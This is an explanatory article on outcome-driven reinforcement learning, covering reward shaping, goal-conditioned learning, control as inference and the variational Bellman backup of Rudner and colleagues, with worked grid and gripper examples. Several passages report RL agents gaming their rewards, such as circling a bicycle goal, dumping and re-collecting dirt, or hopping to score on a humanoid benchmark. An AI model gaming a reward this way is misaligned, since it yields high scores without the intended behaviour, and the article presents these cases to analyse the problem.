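# Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning: Stating a Desired Outcome Instead of Designing a Reward Function

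## Rewards, shaping and goals in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. In its standard form, a person writes a reward function, a rule that gives the agent a number at each step, and the agent learns whatever behaviour collects the largest total. In outcome-driven reinforcement learning, the person instead states an outcome, or goal, which is a state, a set of states or an event that the agent should bring about. The method then derives a learning signal from the agent's interaction with its environment. The argument for this approach is that reward functions are hard to write.

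### States, actions and values

Researchers usually model a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, a reward function and transition dynamics (the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action). A policy is the agent's rule, usually probabilistic, for choosing an action in each state.

In a simple example, an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid, and the goal is the top right corner. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, while every other step gives 0.

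The return of an attempt is the sum of its rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. If γ = 0.9, the shortest route, which takes four steps, earns 0.9³ = 0.729, while a six-step route earns 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the discount alone makes the agent prefer the shorter route.

Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, define the value of an action as the expected return from taking it in a given state and following the policy from then on. This quantity is the Q-function, and it obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

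Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy chooses there, and E is the average over random outcomes. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. On the grid, we can work out the values backwards from the goal. The last move is worth 1, the move before it 0.9 × 1, and the one before that 0.9 × 0.9. The table gives the value of the best action in each cell.

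| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.9 | 1 | goal |
| Centre | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Bottom | 0.729 (start) | 0.81 | 0.9 |

In the centre cell, moving up is worth 0.9. Moving down is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, because the agent then has to move back up.

An agent rarely knows the dynamics in advance, so it estimates Q from experience. In Q-learning, the best-known method, each step produces a correction:

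Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves, and the maximum runs over the actions available in the next state. This kind of update is called a Bellman backup. If all estimates start at zero, the first successful attempt changes only the value of the final move. Later attempts that pass through the same cells can each carry the value one step further back, until it reaches the start. In tasks too large for a table, a neural network called the critic estimates Q.

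The correction uses only a state, an action, a reward and a next state, so it does not depend on why the agent took the action. This allows off-policy learning, in which the agent learns about one policy from data that another policy collected, often an older version of itself. In practice the agent keeps its past transitions in a replay buffer and draws random batches from it for its updates. If an early version of the grid agent reached the goal by chance from the cell beside it, that transition stays in the buffer and every later version can learn from it. For a real robot, reusing data this way saves a lot of time and wear because the robot needs fewer trials.

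### Sparse rewards and the temptation to shape

The grid's reward is sparse, meaning that the agent receives it only on reaching the goal. With nine cells this hardly matters, because an agent moving at random soon gets there. A robot arm that has to push a peg into a hole may try for days without succeeding, and until its first success every backup replaces one zero estimate with another. A dense reward gives information at nearly every step and speeds up learning, but someone has to decide what to reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, places rewards between two extremes: those that are easy to optimise but poorly aligned with what the designer wants, and those, such as a binary completion flag, that are well aligned but too sparse to learn from efficiently.

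Reward shaping is the usual compromise. The designer keeps the true reward and adds terms to guide the agent. Suppose the designer of the grid adds 0.5 for every step that brings the agent closer to the goal and nothing for a step away from it. The direct route now earns four bonuses and the goal reward, for a discounted total of about 2.45. But the agent can also go right, up, left and down, which returns it to where it began, and repeat this loop forever. Two steps in each loop bring it closer to the goal and earn the bonus, for a discounted total of about 2.76. Even in the cell next to the goal, stepping back and forth earns more (2.37) than going in (1.5), so an agent that maximises this reward never reaches the goal.

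This has happened outside toy examples. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes a 1998 paper by Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent earned a reward whenever it headed for the goal and lost nothing when it turned back, so it kept circling its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, a potential, to each state, and let the shaping term for a move from s to s′ be

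F(s, a, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Then every policy that is optimal with the extra term is also optimal without it, and vice versa. Klassen proves this by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation for the optimal Q-function and rearranging, which gives the Bellman equation of the shaped task. The optimal Q-values of the shaped task are therefore the original ones minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, the ranking of the actions does not change.

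On the grid, let Φ be minus half the number of steps to the goal, so the start has a potential of −2 and the goal 0. The first step towards the goal now earns a shaping reward of 0.65, and a step back to the start earns −0.30. Adding up the discounted shaping rewards along any path cancels the intermediate potentials, so the total depends only on where the path began and ended. The direct route earns 2 in shaping and 0.729 for reaching the goal, while endless circling earns only the 2 in shaping, so reaching the goal is again the better choice.

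Ng and colleagues also proved, conversely, that any change to the reward outside this form, apart from rescaling by a positive linear transformation, may produce a suboptimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment. The bonus of 0.5 does not have this form, because a potential that rises on every step forward must fall on the way back.

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policy, but not that it speeds up learning. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values come from the potential. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at the values. The ideal guess is the optimal value function, as Klassen notes, but a designer who could specify that function would have little need for reinforcement learning. This may partly explain why potential-based shaping has not become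 the standard approach. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated humanoid learning to run, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on direct shaping terms, which lack the theorem's guarantee. In that study, potential-based terms barely sped up learning, though they were easier to tune.

### How people write reward functions

Sutton and Barto advise that a reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved", but practitioners usually work differently. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error, which means writing a function, training an agent on it, looking at what the agent does and adjusting the function.

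The same researchers then watched 30 people design a reward function. The task, Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Sixteen of the 30 (53%) submitted a reward function whose optimal policy failed the task in at least one layout of the grid. Most of the functions worked when food and water were in adjacent corners and failed when they were in opposite ones. Shaping was added by 97% of participants, although the available algorithms could learn from the plain sparse score.

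Judging by the transcripts, this may be because most participants (83%) ranked the four situations by how good each seemed and turned the ranking into numbers, while only 30% remarked on how rewards accumulate. One participant, who had training in the field, gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, as a middling state. Under that reward function, the optimal policy was to stand at the water forever and collect 0.3 a step. This is the same problem as with the circling agent.

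The sample calls for some caution. Booth and colleagues counted as an expert anyone who had done reinforcement learning research or passed an in-depth course on it. Most participants were doctoral students, seven were undergraduates, and each had an hour. The computational experiments do not depend on the participants' skill, though, and they point to a second problem. The researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned from them, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings had almost no correlation (0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement). A reward function tuned by trial and error may therefore suit only the settings it was tuned on.

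Published reward functions designed by specialists do not look much better. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, examined 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and judged that 13 of them used shaping, such as rewards for keeping to the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. For nine papers, they could calculate whether the reward function gave a higher total to a drive that goes well until a crash halfway or to a car that stays parked. In seven of the nine, the crash scored higher. None of the nine reward functions set a stricter safety standard than the researchers' estimate for a drunk teenager, though one was for a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply. All eight groups that described their design process had used trial and error. Knox and colleagues saw no blatant loopholes of the circling kind,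 and they suspect that trial and error had removed such loopholes. The errors that remained do not show up as odd behaviour on the screen.

Better tools help somewhat. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to set the eight weights in the reward function of Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Six of them saw a running score of how well their weights agreed with an expert's preferences between pairs of video clips. Agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for agents trained on the rewards of the five who worked without the score. The groups were small, and the 20% average has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which implies that one of the five reward functions worked nearly always and the other four almost never. Both groups did a similar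 amount of work, with about 44 adjustments with the score and 50 without.

Since about 2023, researchers have also used large language models to write reward code, train an agent on it and revise the code. These rewards often outperform human-designed ones on benchmarks, but the benchmark's own reward is usually designed by hand too. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine of 67 learned policies for making a simulated humanoid walk or crawl earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, and the two raters, both members of the research team, found all nine unnatural. Two simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. This is reward hacking, a high score without the intended behaviour, and a more capable search over reward functions does not prevent it when the benchmark's own reward is flawed.

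### Naming the goal instead

Many tasks can be described without a full reward function, because the designer only wants the agent to reach a particular state. *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) treated this as a separate problem. Its DG-learning algorithm has no reward function. Instead, it estimates the expected number of steps from a state to a goal after a given action, using a recursion much like Bellman's. This distance is zero at the goal, and otherwise one plus the smallest expected distance from wherever the action leads. On the three-by-three grid, the best first move has a distance of 4, and bumping into the wall has a distance of 5.

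The goal is a variable in this estimate. The policy takes both the current state and the goal as inputs, so one agent can pursue many goals, and researchers now call this setting goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. The agent can also learn more from each step, because moving from one cell to the next gives information about the distance to every other cell, whichever one the agent was heading for. Kaelbling's companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, describes updating the estimates for all goals after each step. When goals kept changing, this method needed about a tenth as much data as ordinary Q-learning.

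Later work mostly returned to rewards, giving the agent 1 when its state equals the goal and 0 otherwise. This works on a grid but fails in a continuous space. Rudner, Pong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference* that with continuous goals and some randomness in the dynamics, the reward is almost surely zero, however long the agent practises. For example, a gripper's position is a set of real numbers, and a noisy movement has zero probability of ending at exactly the chosen point.

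The usual fix is to set a tolerance, for example by counting anything within a centimetre of the goal as success. The agent can then receive the reward, but the reward is still sparse because a ball of that radius fills only about four millionths of a cubic metre of workspace. The designer must also again choose a number, and a wide tolerance makes learning easier but counts imprecise results as success. Adding a reward for getting closer to the goal brings back shaping.

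### Treating the goal as evidence

The alternative comes from probability theory and needs two tools. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution q departs from another, p:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) · log [q(x) / p(x)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p is the average, over outcomes drawn from q, of the logarithm of the ratio between each outcome's probability under q and its probability under p. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If p picks each of the four moves on the grid with probability ¼, a policy that goes up or right with probability ½ each has a divergence from p of log 2, about 0.69. A policy that always goes right has a divergence of log 4, about 1.39. Measured in the other direction, both divergences would be infinite, because p allows moves that these policies never make.

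Variational inference approximates a distribution that one cannot compute. Suppose the grid agent moves at random and we learn that it was on the goal after its fourth move. Of the 256 equally likely sequences of four moves, only the six with two ups and two rights end there, so each of those six now has probability 1/6. This revised distribution is called the posterior. We can find it by counting sequences in this example, but not for a robot with continuous movements and hundreds of steps.

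One therefore picks a family of manageable distributions and looks for the member q with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. That would seem to require the posterior itself, but an identity gets round it:

log p(evidence) = L(q) + KL(q ‖ posterior)

The left-hand side does not depend on q, so raising L(q) lowers the divergence by the same amount, and one can calculate L(q) without knowing the posterior. Because the divergence is never negative, L(q) is also a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence, which on the grid is log(6/256), about −3.75. A policy that chooses up or right with equal probability, and follows the wall once it meets one, has an L(q) of about −3.81, slightly below the log-probability because the policy favours the two routes along the edges.

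Rudner and colleagues treat the desired outcome as evidence. They assume that the agent reached the goal and infer the actions that would have led there. The designer specifies the goal but does not write a reward function. Instead, the reward is derived from the inference and is based on the log-probability density of the goal as the next state, which the agent estimates from its own experience of the environment. Unlike an exact-match reward, a density can be positive at a single point, and it can be higher for an action that lands near the goal than for one that lands far away. The agent therefore has something to learn from before it has ever succeeded.

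## Inferring actions from a desired outcome

Treating the desired outcome as evidence turns choosing actions into an inference problem. The agent assumes the outcome occurred and infers which actions it probably took. Bayes' rule gives a probability for each action, and the agent can act by sampling from those probabilities. This approach, called control as inference or planning as inference, predates outcome-driven reinforcement learning, and much of the earlier work used it to restate ordinary reward maximisation.

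### A single action

Suppose that a robot can pick up a cup by the handle, which works with probability 0.9, or by the rim, which works with probability 0.5. The calculation starts from an action prior, a distribution over the actions before we take the outcome into account. If the prior gives each grip a probability of ½, Bayes' rule yields

p(grip | success) = p(grip) · p(success | grip) / p(success)

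The denominator is the overall chance of success under the prior, ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7. The posterior policy therefore chooses the handle with probability 0.45/0.7, or about 0.64, and the rim with probability about 0.36. A robot that follows this policy succeeds about 76% of the time, compared with 70% under the prior and 90% if it always used the handle.

The posterior policy does not maximise success because it chooses each grip in proportion to that grip's share of the successes the robot would have if it chose at random. The rim would account for 36% of those successes, so the policy chooses the rim 36% of the time.

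We can also obtain the same policy by maximising the lower bound from variational inference. For one action, the bound is the expected log-probability of success minus the KL divergence of the policy from the prior. The posterior policy achieves the maximum, log 0.7, or −0.36. Always using the handle gives log 0.9 − log 2, or −0.80, because the higher success rate does not make up for the larger divergence from the prior.

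One way to get closer to maximisation is to take the most probable action instead of drawing at random. *Graphical Models for Planning and Imitation in Uncertain Environments* (Verma and Rao, 2005) uses the fact that, under a uniform prior, the most probable plan given the goal is also the plan most likely to reach it. Another way is to divide the log-probability of success by a temperature, as described in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018), a tutorial on the whole approach. A temperature of 0.2 has the same effect as conditioning on five successes in a row with the same grip, and raises the probability of choosing the handle to 0.95. As the temperature approaches zero, the policy approaches the maximising one.

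The result also depends on the prior, which the designer has to choose. If the designer lists three ways of gripping the rim as separate actions, each with a success chance of 0.5, a uniform prior over the four actions lowers the probability of choosing the handle to 0.375 and the success rate to 65%. Levine points out that a uniform prior with an extra term in the reward can replace any non-uniform prior. Adjusting the prior is therefore close to writing a reward function.

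### A goal at a fixed time

Most tasks take several steps. Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, treated the actions as hidden variables with their own priors and computed their posterior, given that the agent reaches the goal within a specified number of steps. Rudner and colleagues begin with a similar case. The agent starts in state s₀ and must be in the goal state g at time t + 1, so it takes the actions a₀ to aₜ. If it drew them from the prior, the probability of a particular sequence of states and actions τ that ends in g would be

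p(τ, g | s₀) = p(a₀ | s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · p(a₁ | s₁) · … · p(aₜ | sₜ) · p(g | sₜ, aₜ)

The posterior over sequences is this product divided by p(g | s₀), the overall probability that the prior leads to the goal. One can compute it exactly for a small grid or for simple Gaussian dynamics. For other environments, Rudner and colleagues look for the best approximation of the form

q(τ | s₀) = π(a₀ | s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · … · π(aₜ | sₜ)

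Here the policy π replaces the prior, but the transition probabilities are still those of the real environment. The last transition is absent because the final state is fixed at g.

The next step is to calculate the divergence of q from the posterior, which is the average logarithm of their ratio. The transition probabilities up to sₜ occur in both distributions and cancel. What remains is Proposition 1 of the paper:

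KL(q ‖ posterior) = log p(g | s₀) − F(π)

F(π) = E[ log p(g | sₜ, aₜ) − Σ KL(π(· | sₖ) ‖ p(· | sₖ)) ]

The sum runs over all steps k from 0 to t. The paper's main text leaves out the last action, but the derivation in its appendix includes it. Since log p(g | s₀) does not depend on the policy, minimising the divergence is the same as maximising F.

On the three-by-three grid with four moves, F is the lower bound L(q) calculated earlier. A policy that chose up or right with equal probability fell slightly short of the maximum, and the formula gives a better one. Three shortest routes lead from the bottom middle cell to the goal, and two of them begin by going up, so the posterior policy goes up with probability 2/3. By symmetry, it goes right with probability 2/3 from the left centre cell. With these two changes, F reaches its maximum of log(6/256).

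F also has the form of a reinforcement learning problem (Corollary 1). The agent receives a reward of log p(g | sₜ, aₜ) at the last step and zero before that, with a penalty at every step for departing from the prior.

The dynamics determine how steeply this reward falls with distance from the goal. Suppose that a gripper's last movement has a normally distributed error along one axis, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Aiming 1 cm away from the goal lowers the reward by 0.5, aiming 3 cm away by 4.5, and aiming 10 cm away by 50. With a standard deviation of 2 cm, aiming 3 cm away would lower the reward by only about 1.1, so reaching the goal would matter less relative to the penalty for leaving the prior. The noise in the robot's movements therefore determines this trade-off, which a designer would otherwise set by hand.

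Rudner and colleagues note that the agent's learned transition model needs to predict only one step ahead, because the agent uses it to compute rewards and not to plan. The model's exact accuracy matters less than whether the log-probability of the goal rises smoothly as the agent approaches it. They expect the usual types of model to have this property.

The fixed time is a serious limitation. Suppose we require the grid agent to be on the goal after exactly five moves, one more than it needs, and let it keep moving if it arrives early. Of the 1,024 sequences, 40 end on the goal, and 12 of those begin with a bump into the outer wall. The posterior policy therefore wastes its first move 30% of the time. With a limit of three moves, no sequence reaches the goal, so there is no posterior.

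### Rewards as probabilities

Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, criticised Attias's method because it requires a time fixed in advance, and because the most probable action sequence does not maximise the expected return. In their model, the length of an attempt is random and equals T with probability (1 − γ) · γᵀ. The agent can receive a reward only at the end of the attempt, and it either receives one or does not. The probability of receiving the reward is (1 − γ) times the expected discounted return.

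In the grid, the shortest route has a return of 0.729 when γ = 0.9. If the attempt instead has a 10% chance of stopping after each move, the chance that it stops on the fourth move is 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729. Discounting future rewards thus has the same effect as a constant risk that the attempt will end.

Finding the policy that makes the reward most likely is therefore the same problem as maximising expected return. Toussaint and Storkey solve it with expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that computes the posterior over actions, adopts it as the new policy and repeats. For the cup, the probability of choosing the handle rises from 0.64 to 0.76, then to 0.85, and approaches 1. Their experiments used a faster version that switches directly to the best action in each state, which makes it effectively equivalent to policy iteration, a standard algorithm for solving Markov decision processes.

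Repeating the inference also corrects an error that a single round makes in tasks with several steps. Suppose that a robot can open a door with a keypad or with a worn button that works 60% of the time. The keypad has two keys. One always opens the door, the other does nothing, and the robot knows which is which. A uniform prior presses the wrong key half the time, so the keypad looks less reliable than the button, and the posterior policy walks to the keypad with probability 0.45 and to the button with probability 0.55. But at the keypad, this policy always presses the right key, so the first round underestimated the keypad's chance of success. A second round of inference, with the posterior policy as the new prior, raises the probability of choosing the keypad to 0.58, and further rounds raise it towards 1.

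The same issue can arise when a generative model trained to predict sequences of states and actions is used as a policy. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (Douglas, 2025) studies such policies, which choose each action conditioned on a fixed goal and the current state.

Levine's tutorial connects rewards to probabilities in another way, building on work by Todorov, Kappen, Ziebart and others. It adds a yes-or-no variable to each time step for whether the step is "optimal", and sets the probability of "yes" to exp(r(s, a)). Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability, but subtracting a suitable constant from any bounded reward ensures that. If the dynamics are deterministic, conditioning on optimality at every step gives each feasible sequence a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

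Levine then defines Q(s, a) as the log-probability that this step and all later ones are optimal. The calculation runs backwards from the last step:

V(s) = log Σ p(a | s) · exp Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

With deterministic dynamics, this is the Bellman equation with a soft maximum instead of the usual maximum. The resulting policy maximises reward plus entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, so researchers call the method maximum entropy reinforcement learning.

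Levine's construction takes a reward supplied by the designer and defines its exponential as a probability, whether or not any real event has that probability. In the outcome-driven approach, Rudner and colleagues instead start from the probability of a real event, the agent's arrival at the goal, and take its logarithm to obtain a reward.

Earlier researchers had also applied inference directly to goals, but their methods were hard to extend to complex robots. Pong (2021) explains why in *Goal-Directed Exploration and Skill Reuse*, a doctoral thesis that contains the same fixed-time derivation. Some of the methods relied on exact inference with value functions that change over time and have to fit in a table or take a Gaussian form.

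### Always, once or at a set time

"Reach the goal" can mean several things. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) replaces the reward with an event e that occurs with probability p(e | s, a) at each step, and distinguishes three types of query. An ALL query conditions on the event happening at every step, which suits tasks such as balancing on a unicycle or avoiding collisions. An AT query conditions on the event happening at one specified time, as in the fixed-time derivation. An ANY query conditions on the event happening at least once before the attempt ends, which is usually what people mean by completing a task.

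Each query has its own backup. The values V(s) follow from Q as in Levine's tutorial, and E is the average over the next state s′.

| Query | Backup for Q(s, a) | Event chances 0.5, then 0.5 | Event chances 0.1, then 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALL | log p(e \| s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)] | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| AT (last step) | as for ALL, but with log p(e \| s, a) only at the specified time | 0.50 | 0.90 |
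| ANY | log( p(e \| s, a) + (1 − p(e \| s, a)) · E[exp V(s′)] ) | 0.75 | 0.91 |

The last two columns compare two ways of behaving over two steps. Under ALL, steady behaviour with a chance of 0.5 at each step does better. Under ANY, one very good step does better, because the backup adds the probability that the event happens now to the probability that it does not happen now but happens later. ALL leads to the same equations as maximum entropy reinforcement learning, with log p(e | s, a) as the reward, whereas ANY needs its own backup.

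ANY also removes the incentive to repeat an event for more reward. Fu and colleagues mention a vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for picking up dirt and can earn more by dumping the dirt and picking it up again. With an ANY query for the event of picking up the dirt, a second pick-up adds nothing once the first has certainly happened. However, an agent following the policy from the backup above keeps trying to cause the event after it has happened, because that policy depends only on the current state and the future. Making the agent indifferent after success also requires tracking the probability that the event has already occurred. This tracking makes no difference if the attempt ends at the first success.

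The researchers compared ALL and ANY on two simulated robots, using hand-designed event probabilities. In one task, an arm threw a block at a target. Over five trials, the average distance to the target was about the same under both queries (0.61 for ANY and 0.59 for ALL), but the closest approach was 0.25 for ANY and 0.36 for ALL. The direction of this difference fits the theory, but the difference is small compared with the spread between trials (0.20 and 0.21). The results for the other robot, which runs, are harder to interpret because its reported minimum distance under ALL (2.01) is larger than its reported average (1.33), which is impossible if both figures measure the same distance over the same attempts.

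For all of these queries, the agent needs only the event's probability and doesn't have to observe the event itself. Fu and colleagues can also learn this probability from examples of success, but each update in their training method requires new attempts by the current policy. Pong cites this as a drawback because new attempts on a real robot are expensive.

### Lucky dynamics

When an action can lead to several states, conditioning exactly on the desired outcome changes the probabilities of those states as well as those of the actions. An attempt's success is evidence both that the agent chose well and that it was lucky. Fu and colleagues write that the next states "conspire" to make good outcomes more likely.

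This luck enters through the backup. With random dynamics, Levine's equation for Q becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

The exponential gives the best next state far more weight than the others, even if a very bad one is just as likely. Levine concludes that an agent using this backup may take extreme risks for a small chance of a high reward.

The remedy is to fix the dynamics. The approximation q may change the policy but has to use the true transition probabilities, as in the fixed-time derivation by Rudner and colleagues. Maximising the lower bound then gives the backup

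Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

which contains an ordinary average.

Suppose a safe action always gives a log-score of −1, while a gamble gives 0 or −10 with equal probability. Exact conditioning scores the gamble at log(½ · e⁰ + ½ · e⁻¹⁰), or −0.69, which is better than the safe action. The variational objective scores it at the average, −5. With a uniform prior over the two actions, the agent gambles 58% of the time under exact conditioning and 2% of the time under the variational objective. Conditioning on success also lowers the inferred chance that the gamble ended badly from its true value of one half to about 1 in 22,000.

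The right answer depends on what the scores mean. If they are utilities, so that −10 is ten times as bad as −1, the gamble loses 5 on average and the safe action loses 1. Exact conditioning then leads to the gamble even though the safe action is better, and holding the dynamics fixed corrects this mistake.

But the scores may be the logarithms of real success probabilities. In that case the safe action succeeds with probability e⁻¹, or 0.37, while the gamble succeeds with probability 0.50, because it leads to certain success half the time and almost certain failure the other half. Someone who only wants the outcome to occur should gamble, so exact conditioning ranks the two actions correctly. The variational objective is too cautious because it averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the probabilities.

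The outcome-driven method falls into this second case, since its reward is the log-probability of reaching the goal. The problem arises from chance events before the last step, when an action may lead either to a state where success is easy or to one where it is nearly impossible. The last step is unaffected because log p(g | sₜ, aₜ) already accounts for the randomness of the final transition. Holding the dynamics fixed therefore prevents the agent from counting on luck, but it can also steer the agent away from a risk that would raise its chance of success.

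### Actions the agent has not tried

All of these calculations assume the success probabilities are known, but a learning agent has to estimate them. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, argue that the usual form of control as inference ignores this uncertainty. Their example is a choice among many actions. One gives a reward of 1, most of the others give slightly less, and a single untested action gives either 2 every time or −2 every time. An agent with many attempts left should try the untested action once, because a single try reveals its reward and loses at most 3 compared with taking the action that gives 1.

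By contrast, an agent that weights actions by the exponential of their expected reward tries the untested action about once in 270 attempts when there are 100 actions and the temperature is 1. This assumes the two possibilities are equally likely, which gives the untested action an expected reward of zero.

The same applies to success probabilities. If one grip is known to work half the time, and another has an even chance of working either always or never, both get the same posterior probability, although a single trial of the second grip would show whether it works. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that modifying the framework slightly to account for the agent's uncertainty leads to K-learning, an existing algorithm that provably performs well. They acknowledge that the unmodified framework has produced good algorithms for problems where exploration is not the main difficulty.

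## The Bellman backup for an unknown arrival time

The fixed-time derivation needs a deadline, and on the three-by-three grid a wrong deadline either wasted moves or made success impossible. In most tasks the designer doesn't know or care when the agent should arrive. Rudner and colleagues therefore treat the arrival time as another unknown and infer it together with the actions. This leads to a Bellman backup in which the agent infers the discount factor at each step, whereas a designer would normally pick a constant.

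### A random arrival time

Let T be the number of steps before the one that brings the agent to the goal g, so T = t means that it arrives at time t + 1. The designer chooses a prior over T. The probability of a sequence τ that ends at the goal at time t + 1 is the fixed-time probability multiplied by this prior:

p(τ, g, T = t | s₀) = p(T = t) · p(a₀ | s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · … · p(aₜ | sₜ) · p(g | sₜ, aₜ)

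Conditioning on the goal now gives a posterior over both the sequence and its length. Suppose the grid agent moves at random and each move has a 10% chance of being the last. Sequences of fewer than four moves have zero posterior probability because they cannot reach the goal. After weighting by the prior, the 40 successful five-move sequences together are 1.5 times as likely as the six successful four-move sequences together. The posterior exists as long as the agent can reach the goal in some number of moves.

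Rudner and colleagues describe the arrival time T as the time at which the agent achieves the outcome, but their formula only requires the agent to be at the goal at time T. Twelve of the 40 five-move sequences are already at the goal after four moves, and the formula still counts them. The two meanings of arrival are the same if the attempt ends when the agent first reaches the goal.

A distribution over all possible times is awkward to learn, so the researchers break it into a chain of yes-or-no events. At each step, given that the agent has not arrived yet, it either arrives now or continues. If cₖ is the inferred probability of "not yet" at time k, then

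q(T = t) = c₁ · c₂ · … · cₜ · (1 − cₜ₊₁)

The prior has the same structure. In the simplest case its probability of continuing is a constant γ, which makes T geometric, with p(T = t) = γᵗ · (1 − γ). The experiments use γ = 0.99, so under the prior the agent arrives after 100 steps on average.

### Theorem 1

As in the fixed-time case, the approximation q keeps the real transition probabilities and replaces the action prior with the policy π. Minimising its divergence from the posterior means maximising

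F = Σ q(T = t) · E[ log p(g | sₜ, aₜ) − Σ KL(π(· | sₖ) ‖ p(· | sₖ)) ] − KL(q(T) ‖ p(T))

The outer sum runs over all arrival times t, and the inner sum runs over the steps k from 0 to t. This objective adds one term to the fixed-time objective, a penalty for arrival times that depart from the prior.

Two rearrangements turn this into a sum over steps. First, the action penalty at step k applies in every sequence that lasts at least k steps, so its total weight is the probability that the agent has not yet arrived, c₁ · … · cₖ. Second, the divergence between the two arrival-time distributions splits into one divergence per step, between the inferred and the prior chance of continuing, with the same weight as that step's penalty. Every term for step t is therefore multiplied by c₁ · … · cₜ, where ordinary discounting uses γᵗ, so the c's act as discount factors.

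Theorem 1 writes the sum as a recursion. With c for the probability of continuing at the current step,

V(s) = E[Q(s, a)] − KL(π(· | s) ‖ p(· | s))

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + c · E[V(s′)]

r(s, a) = (1 − c) · log p(g | s, a) − KL(c ‖ γ)

where KL(c ‖ γ) = c · log(c/γ) + (1 − c) · log[(1 − c)/(1 − γ)].

The value V(s) is the average value of the policy's actions minus a penalty for departing from the action prior. The derivation gives this minus sign, but the paper's later definition of the backup has a plus sign, which Pong repeats in his thesis. A plus sign would reward the agent for departing from the prior.

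The Q-function has the form of the standard Bellman equation with c as the discount. With probability c the agent has not arrived, and the backup uses the value of the next state. With probability 1 − c it arrives now and receives the log-probability of the goal as the next state, which is the first term of the reward. The second term penalizes inferring an arrival that is unlikely under the prior.

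When c is close to 1, the reward is about log 0.99, a penalty of 0.01 per step regardless of the agent's location. When c is close to 0, the reward is log p(g | s, a) − 4.6, where 4.6 is the logarithm of 100 and reflects the prior's 1% chance of arriving at that step. An agent far from the goal but with a good route to it therefore receives a small penalty for each step, and the log-probability of the goal enters the reward at the end.

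The theorem also states that

log p(g | s₀) = V(s₀) + KL(q ‖ posterior)

so V(s₀) is the lower bound L(q) from variational inference, now for an unknown arrival time.

The reward changes as the agent learns, because c depends on the agent's own estimates of the future. Rudner and colleagues plotted the reward for a task in which a point has to move around a box. After 4,000 to 8,000 steps of experience, it was fairly flat near the goal and sloped only further away. After 20,000 steps, it was much steeper near the goal, and the penalty in the opposite corner had grown from 1.6 to 107. The designer supplies the goal, the two priors and a type of transition model, but has no fixed reward function to check in advance.

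### Inferring the discount

For a given policy and critic, there is a formula for the best c. The terms that contain it are

(1 − c) · log p(g | s, a) + c · E[V(s′)] − KL(c ‖ γ)

The first two terms change linearly with c, and the divergence is strictly convex, so there is exactly one maximum. Setting the derivative to zero gives the rule behind Proposition 2:

log[c/(1 − c)] = E[V(s′)] − log p(g | s, a) + log[γ/(1 − γ)]

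The left-hand side is the log-odds that the agent has not yet arrived. The prior contributes 4.6 when γ = 0.99. The other two terms compare the prospect of reaching the goal later with the chance of reaching it on this step. If the agent is likely to reach the goal now and its prospects afterwards are worse, c falls and the backup relies more on the immediate reward.

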